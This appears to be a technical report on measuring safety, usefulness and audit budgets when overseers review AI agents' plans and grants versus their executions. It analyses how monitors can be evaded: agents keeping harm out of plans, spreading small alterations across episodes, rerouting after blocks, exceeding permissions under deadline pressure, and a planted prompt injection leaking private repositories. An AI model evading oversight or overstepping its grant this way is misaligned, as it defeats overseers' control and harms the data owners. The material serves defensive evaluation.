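# Measuring safety, usefulness and audit budgets when overseers inspect an AI agent's plans instead of its actions

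## Plans, grants, actions and the three quantities measured

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, querying databases, sending messages or spending money. Oversight means a person or a trusted program checks the agent's work and can stop it. Evaluations of oversight usually report how much harm it prevents (safety), how much useful work the agent still completes (usefulness) and how much reviewing it takes (the audit budget).

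These three measures are easiest to apply when an overseer reviews one action at a time. Many overseers instead approve a written plan or a permission, under which an agent takes hundreds of actions without further review. The measures can still be computed, but their meanings change slightly.

### One migration, seen at four levels

Suppose a company wants to move its customer records from an old database to a new one. It gives the job to an orchestrator, a model that divides a task and hands the pieces to other agents. The whole task, from request to final result, is one episode. Before acting, the orchestrator writes a plan:

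1. List the tables in the old database and count their rows.
2. Create matching tables in the new database.
3. Copy the customer records across in batches.
4. Compare the row counts and a sample of records.
5. Correct any records that differ.
6. Report the result and leave the old database unchanged.

It also requests a grant, which is permission to use stated tools, data or money within stated limits. Here the grant is permission to read the old database and write to the new one for four hours. Other agents then do the copying. The execution is the actions they actually take and the effects of those actions.

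| What the overseer reviews | What is visible | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Six intended steps, in order | The exact commands, and whether the agents will keep to the steps |
| Grant | Which databases, read or write, for how long | Which of the many permitted courses of action the agents will take |
| Single action | One command and its arguments | Often its effect, and its place in the sequence |
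| Final effects | The contents of both databases afterwards | Anything that left no record, such as data an agent read and passed on |

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in a command's arguments. Step 3 reads the same whether the copying command names the right table or the wrong one. Reviewing individual actions helps with this only partly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script, where the command looks routine but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

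An overseer who waits for the final effects has the most evidence but can act only after the harm is done, and even then the evidence may be incomplete. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Agents* that an auditor cannot later recreate evidence that nobody captured.

Grants vary greatly in how much they permit. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product developer Vivek Vuppala describes a very narrow grant that lets an agent submit one request for viewing access to one dashboard and expires if unused. Reviewing that grant is nearly the same as reviewing the action. The migration grant permits far more, including filling the new database with wrong values. A standing grant, which an overseer reviews once and agents then use in many episodes, permits even more.

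*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much automated auditors can learn from a grant alone. The auditors examined 1,187 declared agent configurations and identified which declared capabilities exceeded what the task needed. The best auditor scored 0.695 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect auditor. This was modestly better than flagging every capability, which scored 0.601. The test measured detection of excess permission, which is a weaker criterion than harm.

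### Why review only plans and grants

The simplest reason to review plans instead of actions is the number of actions. If the migration takes 400 actions and a reviewer spends half a minute on each, the review takes 200 minutes of the four hours. Reading the plan and the grant might take ten minutes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors, states that approving each action becomes impossible as agents' action chains grow, and lists reviewing plans before execution as one alternative.

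People also review single actions badly when there are many of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, about 17% when it appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for that automated check, and the testers might have taken more care on their own projects, but neither fact easily explains the decline within sessions.

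The 290 user reports about agents and files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* show a similar pattern. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had let actions run without prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that sending more actions to a tired reviewer can make a system less safe, because the dangerous request arrives among hundreds of harmless ones.

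Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of single permission requests. The gap suggests that users read plans more carefully, but it is weak evidence of how well they detect unsafe plans, since they reject plans for many reasons, including bad design. Reading a plan also takes effort. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists keeping track of a multi-step plan among the demands on a reviewer's memory that current interfaces do not support.

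People seldom read the messages between agents. In the migration, the orchestrator tells another agent which tables to copy, but the company sees only the plan and the final report. These messages also matter for automated checks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the orchestrator's instruction takes the place of the user's message for the agent that receives the work, so every delegated task looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the work when the orchestrator delegates it and again when the results come back. Records kept for later inspection may not show these messages either, since Nian and colleagues find that such records often omit handoffs between agents or represent them poorly.

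### The measures when each action gets its own review

An audit is a costly review of a plan, a grant or an execution. Its detection probability, $d$, is the chance that it flags its object when the object is harmful. A false alarm is a flag on a harmless object, and $f$ is the chance of one. Take an episode of $N$ actions in which an overseer reviews a randomly chosen share $q$, spends $c$ minutes on each review, and blocks whatever the review flags. Then:

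- safety, the expected share of harmful actions prevented, is $qd$;
- usefulness, the expected share of harmless actions that go ahead, is $1 - qf$;
- the audit budget spent is $Nqc$ minutes.

If the overseer reviews half of 400 actions at half a minute each, with $d = 0.8$ and $f = 0.02$, it prevents 40% of harmful actions, lets 99% of harmless ones through and spends 100 minutes. "Prevented" here means stopped before any harmful effect. An overseer can also catch a harmful action after its effect, and evaluations differ in how they count that. When researchers assume that the model may try to undermine its overseers, the safety figure becomes an estimate of how likely the oversight is to succeed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists combining several control strategies and estimating their joint probability of success as a research approach.

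Nian and colleagues report a small test of Aegis, a program that intercepts an agent's calls to outside tools before they run. The test shows where $d$ and $f$ come from.

| | Harmful calls | Harmless calls |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 48 (detections) | 6 (false alarms) |
| Let through | 0 (misses) | 494 (correct passes) |
| Total | 48 | 500 |

Each rate comes from one column. The detection probability is 48/48, or 100%, and the false alarm rate is 6/500, or 1.2%. The median check took 8.3 milliseconds, so the budget hardly matters for a program of this kind. The true detection probability may be below 100%, because even a random sample of 48 attacks with no misses is compatible with a true miss rate of about 6%, and these attacks were curated, not sampled at random.

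Harmful calls are also presumably much rarer in ordinary work than in the table, where they make up one in eleven. In a stream of 10,000 calls with ten harmful ones, the same two rates would produce ten correct flags and about 120 false alarms that someone has to deal with.

Overseers can usually reduce false alarms by accepting more misses, or the reverse. The automated check in Claude Code has a fast first stage and a slower second stage that rechecks whatever the first flags. According to Anthropic, the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 1.8% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. With the second stage added, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 5.7%.

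Usefulness per action and usefulness per task can differ greatly, depending on what happens after a false alarm. Claude Code returns the refusal to the agent, which can try another route, and a person takes over after three refusals in a row or twenty in total. If any false alarm ended the episode instead, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, with errors independent, would cause about 80% of 400-action migrations to fail, even though 99.6% of harmless actions passed review.

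### Average and worst case

A single detection probability doesn't show the mix of attacks it averages over. If attacks of type $k$ make up a share $w_k$ of the test set and the overseer detects them with probability $d_k$, the average is $\sum_k w_k d_k$. The worst-case estimate is the smallest $d_k$, which assumes that the agent chooses the type of attack the overseer detects least well.

Anthropic's figures show that a check's average miss rate can be well below its worst-case rate. Besides the synthetic leaks, the company tested its check on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. Pooling the two sets gives a miss rate of about 6%, because the leaks outnumber the real cases by nearly twenty to one, while weighting the two types equally gives about 11%. The worst-case miss rate is 17% under any weighting, though with only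 52 cases its 95% interval is roughly 9% to 30%.

Which figure to use depends on the threat. For honest mistakes, an average is the right summary if the test set resembles real work. Test sets often don't. For example, the check missed 7% in a later test on attacks built to find its weak points, and Anthropic warns against reading this as the miss rate on real traffic. For an agent that might choose when to act, the average overstates safety. The human testers' 13.6% falls to about 5% if the dangerous command always comes late in a long session. A worst case over the types in a test set also covers only the types that somebody thought to test.

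### Three assumptions that plan review breaks

All of this arithmetic assumes that the overseer reviews the thing that would cause the harm. That holds when the overseer reviews commands, but a plan is only a description, and any harm comes from the execution. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, therefore score a plan's quality separately from the agent's adherence to it. They could score neither in two of their three datasets, because the agents' records contained no explicit plan.

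The difference between what an overseer approved and what the agents did is the plan-execution gap. Vuppala met a small case of it in testing, when an agent built to file access requests tried to change the permission directly after a tester mentioned a deadline. The gap puts a ceiling on what plan review can achieve. Suppose that a share $s$ of harmful executions follow from plans that show the harm, and that the rest follow from plans that look harmless and draw flags only at the false alarm rate. The chance of flagging a harmful execution in advance is then

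$$sd + (1-s)f.$$

With $s = 0.4$, $d = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$, the overall detection rate is 39%. Testing the reviewer only on visibly harmful plans would have given 90%.

The arithmetic also assumes that one review covers one event. Suppose the migration contains ten harmful actions and any review, of an action or of the plan, has a 90% chance of flagging what is wrong. Either way, the overseer prevents nine of the ten on average. But the chance that all ten get through is one in ten billion with ten independent reviews, and one in ten with a single review of the plan. Reviewing the plan takes less effort (ten minutes spread over 400 actions is 1.5 seconds each), but one missed problem can let every harmful action through. Standing grants can make failures larger still, because one decision can cover all later sessions. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have given such a grant,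 by either switching off permission prompts or clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands.

The one-in-ten-billion figure depends entirely on the remaining assumption, that each review succeeds or fails independently of the others. The testers' falling refusal rate suggests that earlier reviews make later ones less effective. Different reviewers may also miss the same things. In that experiment the automated check let 116 dangerous commands through. The testers refused 6 of them, but would have refused about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to those of the automated check. The harmful actions can also be related, when one agent chooses them all for one purpose. In a campaign, a set of episodes that together serve one harmful aim, an agent might alter forty customer records in each of ten migrations, and a reviewer who saw any one of them could reasonably take it for a copying error.

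## When an attack counts as caught and a task as done

A reviewer who mistakes altered customer records for a copying error has missed an attack. The attack may still fail because the new database rejects the altered values, or a customer's complaint may expose it a month later. Evaluators have to decide how to score each of these outcomes, and under plan review their decision can change the results a great deal. They also have to decide how to score useful work, because an agent may not finish a task even after its plan is approved.

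### Five ways an attack can end

Suppose that an agent in the migration tries to send customer records to an outside address. The attempt can end in five ways:

- A reviewer sees the transfer in the plan and rejects it.
- The plan looks harmless, but a check stops the transfer during execution, before any record leaves.
- The records leave, and an auditor discovers this afterwards.
- The records leave, and nobody ever discovers it.
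- The transfer fails for an unrelated reason. The reviewer might have rejected the plan as inefficient, or the network might have gone down.

The table applies three possible counting rules to these outcomes.

| How the attack ends | Prevented | Caught, before or after the effect | Caught by plan review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer rejects the harmful plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Check stops the transfer during execution | Yes | Yes | No |
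| Auditor discovers it afterwards | No | Yes | No |
| Nobody discovers it | No | No | No |
| Transfer fails for an unrelated reason | Yes | No | No |

An attack that fails by luck counts as prevented because no harm occurred, even though it could succeed next time. Evaluators can remove most such cases by first confirming that the attack works when nobody interferes. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a version of this check on public workflows built with n8n, an automation tool. They replayed each workflow twice with the same content, once with a person approving an action and once with the person rejecting it. Of the 67 pairs that ran to the end, they dropped two because the effect did not occur even with approval, so rejection could not have prevented it.

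Counting flags can mislead too, because some flags stop nothing. Anthropic explains that when another agent returns delegated work to Claude Code's orchestrator, the automated check can only attach a warning, and by then the agent has already acted. In most of the cases Anthropic examined where the check let a dangerous action through, it had correctly identified the action, such as a deletion, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

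The company can reverse some harm, for example by restoring a damaged database from a backup, but it cannot recall leaked records. An evaluator who looks only at the final state would miss harm that somebody later repaired. Deng and colleagues therefore count a forbidden effect as a violation even if the agent reverses it, and *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) likewise keeps harm on the record after recovery. This seems right for measuring prevention. Repair still matters to the company, so evaluators can report it separately.

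Evaluators can count undiscovered attacks only in tests, where they planted the attacks themselves. Records of real work include only what somebody noticed. Anthropic's 52 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions, for example, came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later review flagged it. The check missed 17% of those cases, but it may miss a larger share of the actions that nobody noticed.

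Evaluators should report prevention and later detection separately. A combined figure rises whenever the company audits more finished work, even if just as much harm occurs. One reasonable argument for combining them is that a company that discovers a leak can withdraw the agent's standing grant and so prevent further leaks. But this benefit already appears in the prevention rate of the later episodes, so crediting it to the first episode as well counts it twice.

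### One thousand attacks

An example with 1,000 attack episodes illustrates the difference. In 600 of them the harm is visible in the plan, and in the other 400 the plan looks harmless and the harm appears only in execution. Plan review flags 90% of the attacks with visible harm and 5% of the execution-only attacks, and every flag blocks the episode. An auditor then examines a random 10% of the executions that went ahead and recognises 80% of the harmful ones in that sample.

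| | Harm visible in the plan | Harm only in execution | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Plan review blocks | 540 | 20 | 560 |
| Auditor discovers afterwards | 4.8 | 30.4 | 35.2 |
| Nobody discovers | 55.2 | 349.6 | 404.8 |

The reviewer detects 90% of visibly harmful plans, but the company prevents only 56% of attacks. In the worst case, where an agent always keeps the harm out of its plan, the company prevents an estimated 5%. Later audits raise the share of attacks caught to 59.5%, but prevention stays at 56% because the auditor finds attacks only after they have had their effect. If the auditor examined every execution instead of a tenth of them, the company would catch 91.2% of attacks, but agents would still have carried out 440 attacks.

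Later audits improve the worst case more than the average. They raise the share of attacks caught from 5% to 12.6% against an agent whose attacks are all execution-only. This helps a company that wants to know whether something is wrong at all, although 95% of those attacks would still have succeeded.

Even the 56% is somewhat too high. It includes 20 execution-only attacks that plan review blocked although their plans looked harmless. The reviewer flagged these for some reason other than the harm, so they belong with the attacks that fail for unrelated reasons. Without them, the reviewer prevented 54% of attacks by recognising the harm, and the share caught falls to 57.5%.

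If 900 of the 1,000 plans had shown the harm, the same reviewer would have prevented 81.5%. Evaluators should therefore report the two columns separately so that readers who expect a different mix of attacks can recompute the total.

### When a grant is harmful

The example assumes that everyone agrees which plans are harmful. Grants are harder to label because a grant sets limits and lets the agent choose what to do within them. If a grant counts as harmful whenever it permits harm, then nearly every useful grant is harmful, including the migration grant, and a reviewer can reach a perfect detection rate by rejecting every grant.

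Evaluators could instead call a grant harmful only when it leads to harm. The label would then depend on what agents do later. Reviewers at two companies could approve identical grants, and only one of them would be counted as having made a mistake. A standing grant that agents used harmlessly in 499 episodes would become harmful if it led to harm in the 500th.

Several researchers compare the permissions an agent is granted with those its task needs. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, used 600 office tasks, each labelled with the smallest sufficient set out of 15 permissions, and used 100 of them to test how well automated classifiers choose which permissions to grant. A small specialised model granted at least one unnecessary permission in 23% of tasks, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a general model, did so in 42%. This standard is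 practical because evaluators can apply it before execution begins.

But excess permission is so common that checking for it hardly separates dangerous grants from ordinary ones. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) cite a vendor's analysis in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-sharing site GitHub. The standard can also miss harm, since an agent could ruin the new database with the migration grant even though that grant includes only the permissions the task needs.

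Measuring how much a grant exposes is more informative. Noyan weights each permission from 1 to 3 by severity, so an agent with all 15 permissions has an exposure of 31. Limiting agents to their department's permissions removes 27.9% of the total exposure, and adding the classifier removes 84.4%. Removing a permission improves these figures even if the task needed it, so they mean little without the number of tasks the limits obstruct. They also don't measure the rate of attacks prevented, which depends on what agents try to do.

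Parkinson and colleagues describe an agent that needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues of one GitHub repository. A common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. In a reported attack, instructions planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token limited to reading the one repository would have prevented this even if nobody had recognised the attack. In the table of outcomes, such an attack counts as prevented, not caught. So does an attack that fails because the network goes down, although the company did nothing to prevent that one. Evaluators who want to credit narrow grants therefore need to record why each attack failed.

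### Whether permissions can spread

A reviewer may also want to know whether the agent that receives a permission can pass it on. The orchestrator in the migration gives permissions to other agents, which might create more agents and pass the permissions to them. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether an algorithm can answer this kind of question.

Their model is a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file, program or other object. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over the object. Commands change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present and then performs simple operations, such as adding or deleting a right or creating a row. For example, a command might let the owner of a file give another program the right to read it. A right leaks if some sequence of commands could put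 it in a cell that did not contain it before.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every system of this kind, whether a given right can leak. They showed that the table can imitate any Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each row represents one position on the tape, the rights record the symbols and the state of the machine, and the commands carry out its moves. One right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can predict whether every Turing machine will reach that state, so none can predict whether a right will leak in every such system.

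The proof rules out a single method for all systems, but many particular systems are easy to check. An algorithm exists if each command performs only one operation. Tripunitara and Li later corrected an error in the 1976 analysis of how hard that case is, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. An algorithm also exists if commands cannot create new rows or columns, but its running time probably grows exponentially with the size of the table. *Foundational Results*, a chapter in a computer security textbook, mentions a 1976 system by Jones, Lipton and Snyder that can be checked in time proportional to its size.

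Harrison and colleagues also addressed grants that merely permit harm. They wrote that leaks are "not necessarily" bad, because owners share files on purpose. They therefore removed the owner and other trusted parties from the table before asking whether a right can spread. For an agent's grant, the corresponding question is whether agents the company does not trust could cause a specific harm without help from anyone it does trust. This question is narrower than whether the grant permits harm, and it can have a useful answer.

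In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) similarly prove that no algorithm can predict whether an agent built on a language model will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. If the agent's memory and running time have fixed limits, an algorithm exists but is impractically slow in the worst case. They also show that agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. Approving the orchestrator's grants one by one therefore does not establish that the combination is safe.

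All these results concern the hardest cases. In an easier case, where the migration grant names two databases and forbids the agents to pass permissions on, a reviewer can list everything the grant allows.

### What a monitor can enforce

Reviewers can approve a broader grant if a program watches the execution and halts the agent before it breaks a rule. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules such a monitor can enforce. The monitor sees only the steps taken so far in the current execution, so it can enforce a rule only if every violation becomes recognisable at some definite step, from that execution alone. Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property. The table applies Schneider's analysis to the migration.

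| Rule for the migration | Can a monitor enforce it by halting the agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never write to the old database | Yes | The monitor sees each forbidden command before it runs |
| Send no messages after reading customer records | Yes | The monitor only has to remember whether a read has occurred |
| Reveal nothing about customer records in any message | No | The answer depends on what the agent would have sent if the records had been different |
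| Eventually copy every record | No | An unfinished execution could always still finish |

A company that wants to keep customer records secret can substitute a stricter rule, such as forbidding all messages after a read. The monitor would then also stop harmless messages, including the final report in step 6 of the migration plan. Better detection would not remove these false alarms, because they come from the rule itself.

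Schneider's analysis also shows why usefulness needs its own measure. Halting an agent never breaks a rule that this kind of monitor can enforce, so a monitor that halted every agent at its first step would enforce all such rules perfectly, but the agents would complete no tasks.

Even an enforceable rule protects the company only if its terms cover everything they should. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages, which works only if the monitor recognises every way of sending one, however obscure. A monitor can also enforce a limit on how many execution steps anyone waits, but not a limit of ten seconds, because time keeps passing after it halts the program.

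### What restricted grants make checkable

If a company limits the form of its grants, it can check some of their consequences completely before approving them. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) considers a policy language with two counters that can go up and down, and rules that can test whether a counter is at zero. No algorithm can decide, for every policy in that language, whether the policy forbids anything at all. An algorithm can decide this for a more restricted language where, among other limits, the counters can only go up. The restricted language still covers many practical rules, such as a cap on messages per recipient, a quota on spending, or a ban on sending anything after the company revokes permission.

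*Tether* (2026) describes how to check a particular policy. The user supplies the policy, a starting state and a description of a bad state, such as one in which secret data has reached the agent. A language model then tries to write either a proof that the agent can never reach the bad state or a sequence of steps that reaches it. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verifies any proof, so nobody has to trust the language model's reasoning. The search may also produce neither. The policy in *Tether*'s benchmark has 24 rules and many exceptions, enough to make mistakes hard to see by reading.

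Companies can also restrict combinations of permissions. Parkinson and colleagues propose that no agent should handle untrusted input, sensitive data and an outside channel in the same session. An agent that has read sensitive data would stay marked until the session ends, even if it gives up the permission, because the data is still in its memory. They have not yet tested the proposal. Noyan's measurements suggest that such rules can block a lot of legitimate work if the permissions are coarse. When Noyan switched the classifier off and relied on forbidding certain combinations within department limits, the rules removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the exposure in three departments and blocked 6% to 31% of their legitimate tasks.

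When measuring safety, a proof changes which attacks are worth testing. Suppose that, in the example of 1,000 attacks, a restricted grant makes 200 of the 400 execution-only attacks impossible. Prevention rises from 56% to 75%, because the company now stops those 200 with certainty and plan review still blocks 10 of the other 200. The worst-case estimate stays at 5%, because an agent can still choose one of those other 200. A grant improves the worst case only if it eliminates all the remaining attacks that plan review seldom detects.

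### Rates per action and rates per episode

Evaluators also have to choose whether to count harmful actions or harmful episodes. If an agent takes 40 actions in every episode and one of them leaks customer records, 2.5% of its actions but 100% of its episodes are harmful. If it adds harmless work around the same attack and takes 400 actions, the rate per action falls to 0.25%, though the company loses the same records. Yu and colleagues prove that, in general, a limit on the harmful share of actions does not limit the share of episodes with harm.

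Converting one rate into the other requires knowing how the actions combine to cause harm. In the earlier case of ten harmful actions and ten independent reviews that each succeed 90% of the time, the overseer almost always prevents a harm that requires all ten actions. If any one action is enough, the overseer must stop all ten, which happens 35% of the time. Altering a single customer's record may be harmful on its own, while a program an agent assembles from ten parts may do nothing until the last part is in place.

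*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of research on specifying and enforcing safe behaviour, reports that agents sometimes find another unsafe route after a system blocks the direct one. The action-level record then shows a successful block even though the episode ends in harm. According to the survey, most existing systems verify the safety of actions, and none reliably ensures the safety of whole tasks at scale. Since a plan covers a whole task, evaluators who compare plan review with action review should score both on what has happened by the end of the episode.

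The same conversion applies to false alarms. If a check wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, independently, and a task takes 30 actions, then 26% of harmless episodes ($1 - 0.99^{30}$) have at least one false alarm. A plan reviewer who wrongly flags 5% of harmless plans interrupts only 5% of harmless episodes, about a fifth as many.

A false alarm on a plan can block the whole task, whereas a false alarm on an action often leads to just one retry. If every rejected plan is final, plan review loses 5% of harmless tasks. Action review loses fewer as long as no more than about one in six of its false alarms ends the task. If agents can revise and resubmit rejected plans, plan review loses fewer tasks but takes longer.

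False alarms may also cluster. A check that wrongly flags one tool might interrupt the same episode three times and most others not at all. If false alarms average 0.3 per episode, as in the example, and each affected episode has three, 10% of episodes would be interrupted instead of 26%.

A very low rate of false alarms per action can produce a noticeable rate per session. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code's automated check, about 10% of sessions include at least one refusal. On its own employees' work, Anthropic measured a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action. At that rate, if false alarms are independent, about 10% of sessions with 26 checked actions would include at least one. This calculation is not an estimate of Gusto's false-alarm rate, because some of Gusto's refusals were presumably correct and its work may differ from Anthropic's.

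### Counting finished tasks

Interruptions matter mainly because they can keep agents from finishing their work. Under plan review, usefulness is best defined as the share of permissible tasks, meaning those the company would want done, that agents finish correctly and in time. Refusing a harmful task therefore does not lower usefulness. Permissible tasks lost to rejected plans, narrowed grants or repeated approvals still count in the total. If tasks with rejected plans were left out, a reviewer could raise the figure by approving only the easiest tasks.

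Tasks can be lost at several points. Suppose a company submits 1,000 permissible tasks, all of which agents would finish in time without review. Reviewers wrongly reject 50 plans. Agents revise 30 of these and still finish in time, so the company loses 20 tasks. Of the remaining 980 tasks, 110 receive a grant that lacks a necessary permission. Agents obtain the permission in time to finish 60 of them, but not the other 50. Ten more tasks miss the deadline while an agent waits for somebody to approve the same work again. The company finishes 920 tasks, so usefulness is 92%, whereas an estimate based only on the reviewers' false-alarm rate would have been 95%.

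The figure of 110 incomplete grants is realistic. In Noyan's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 withheld at least one necessary permission in 11% of tasks. The small specialised model did so in 21%, but it granted fewer unnecessary permissions than Haiku. A task missing a necessary permission either fails or needs a retry or a person's help. Before the test, Noyan had set a standard for use in real companies, which required that fewer than 10% of tasks lack a permission and that at least 90% of the permissions granted be necessary (a precision of 0.90). None of the six settings Noyan tried for either model met both requirements.

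Deng and colleagues require an agent to complete every action that a person has approved within a fixed number of turns, as long as the action is still possible and the conditions of the approval still hold. If the agent asks for approval again, they count the work as unfinished. Some of these requests are justified, for instance when an agent discovers that an exchange will cost more than the customer expected. Deng and colleagues record these separately from requests to approve the same thing again, because removing justified requests would raise the completion rate, but people would no longer be giving meaningful consent. In their main test, agents completed 293 of 300 approved tasks.

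An episode can also combine permissible and harmful work. Suppose an agent plans to migrate the records and also send a copy elsewhere. Rejecting the whole plan prevents the harm but loses the migration, while approving the migration and forbidding the copy may prevent the harm and still get the records migrated. After a mixed decision like this, Deng and colleagues require the agent to finish what the person approved and leave undone what the person rejected, and they score each requirement separately.

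In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small language model to avoid using more authority than its tasks required. They report a combined measure, "safe success", alongside separate ones. Safe success rose from 64.36% to 98.48%, while errors involving excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from completing tasks properly rather than from greater restraint, which the combined figure alone does not show.

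Evaluations should also count time and effort. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends judging restrictions on agents by wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks they prevent. A deadline captures delay only when a task finishes late. Reviews and repeated approvals take up people's time even when every task finishes on time, and that time comes out of the audit budget.

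Review sometimes increases usefulness. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes tests in which small programs checked an agent's actions against the rules and the state of a database before the actions ran. Blocking a wrong action could raise the share of tasks completed, because the action would have silently corrupted the database and made the task impossible to finish. In the migration, a check that blocks the agent from writing one customer's address into another customer's record might save the whole job. The right baseline for usefulness is the same set of tasks without review, which agents may well finish less often.

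## Dividing an audit budget between plans and executions

Time that reviewers spend reading agents' plans is time they can't spend checking what the agents did. The best division depends on how long each kind of audit takes, what it detects, how much more the company values preventing harm than discovering it afterward, and whether agents can adapt to the division the company chooses.

### A model of the budget

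Take a period with $N$ episodes and $B$ minutes of review. The company audits a randomly chosen share $x$ of the plans, at $c_P$ minutes each, and a randomly chosen share $y$ of the executions, at $c_E$ minutes each. It can afford any combination that satisfies

$$N(xc_P + yc_E) \le B.$$

This slightly overstates the cost, because an episode has no execution to audit if a reviewer rejects its plan.

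Let $a$ be the chance that a plan audit flags an attack and $e$ the chance that an execution audit does. If the two audits miss attacks independently, the chance of catching an attack is

$$xa + (1 - xa)\,ye.$$

The $xa$ part of the formula is prevention, and the rest is later detection. The company has to compute the formula separately for each kind of harm, because $a$ differs greatly between harm that is visible in the plan and harm that appears only in the execution.

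### What one hundred hours can buy

Suppose the company runs 1,000 episodes, nearly all of them harmless. A plan audit takes 6 minutes, an execution audit takes 60, and the company has 100 hours for auditing. It can audit every plan, 100 executions, or some of each. As in the earlier example, 60% of attacks are visible in the plan. A plan audit flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest, while an execution audit recognises 80% of attacks, whether or not they are visible in the plan.

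| Use of 100 hours | Visible in the plan | Only in execution | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every plan | 90% | 5% | 56% | 5% |
| Audit half the plans and 5% of executions | 47% | 6% | 31% | 6% |
| Audit 10% of executions | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |

On average, plan audits catch seven times as many attacks as execution audits. In the worst case, execution audits do better, but their 8% is still a poor result. Splitting the budget gives results in between.

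The average depends little on the assumed mix of attacks. Plan audits would still catch more than execution audits even if only 4% of attacks were visible in the plan, because reviewers can read every plan but only a tenth of the executions. Whether the agent can choose to keep harm out of its plan matters much more. The company should read plans if it is worried about mistakes, or about attackers who don't know about the review. Execution audits do better in the table against an agent that knows how the review works.

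Execution audits also interfere less with useful work, because an auditor who examines a finished execution interrupts nothing.

### The break-even rule

One hour buys ten plan audits or one execution audit. Against execution-only attacks, ten plan audits give ten chances of size $a$, and one execution audit gives a single chance of 0.8. Plan audits therefore win in the worst case when $10a > 0.8$, or when $a$ is above 8%. In general, they win when

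$$a > e\,\frac{c_P}{c_E}.$$

The times in this example are invented, but the rule depends only on their ratio. If auditors needed three hours for each execution instead of one, the break-even point would fall to 2.7%, and plan review at 5% would be better even in the worst case.

A plan reviewer could exceed the 8% mark without noticing any harm. Execution-only attacks have plans that look harmless, so the 5% in the example is the reviewer's false-alarm rate. A reviewer who rejected one plan in ten at random would "detect" 10% of these attacks and beat the execution auditors, but would also reject a tenth of all useful work. Evaluators should therefore fix the false-alarm rate at a level the company can tolerate when they apply the rule. They should also check whether reviewers flag execution-only attacks more often than harmless plans.

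The rule changes slightly once the company has more than enough time to audit every plan. With 200 hours, it could audit every plan and a tenth of the executions and, as in the earlier example, catch 59.5% of attacks on average and 12.6% in the worst case. If it instead audited only executions, it could check a fifth of them and catch 16% of attacks in both cases. The break-even point rises from 8% to 8.7%, because execution auditors would have caught some of the attacks that plan reviewers stop.

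If an overseer spends an hour reviewing a standing grant that agents use in 500 episodes, the review takes about 7 seconds per episode, and the break-even point under this rule is 0.16%. But the rule compares only expected shares, so it does not account for the fact that a single mistake with the grant exposes all 500 episodes.

### The cost of approving the same work again

An agent may need to revise its plan during the migration. For example, it may find that the new database doesn't accept long addresses and ask to change a table it had planned to leave alone. If each episode has one such revision and reviewing it takes another 6 minutes, plan review takes 12 minutes per episode. The 100 hours then cover only 500 episodes, so plan audits prevent 28% of attacks on average and 2.5% in the worst case. The break-even point doubles to 16%.

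If the extra review has an independent 5% chance of flagging an execution-only attack, the two reviews together flag 9.75% of such attacks, which is still well below 16%. Shorter reviews help more. If the reviewer reads only the change and takes 2 minutes, the break-even point is 10.7%.

Each further re-approval adds 8 percentage points. With six re-approvals per episode, the company could review only one episode in seven, and plan audits would catch no more attacks on average than execution audits do. A company that expects many changes should therefore measure how often agents come back for approval before deciding that plan review uses little of the audit budget.

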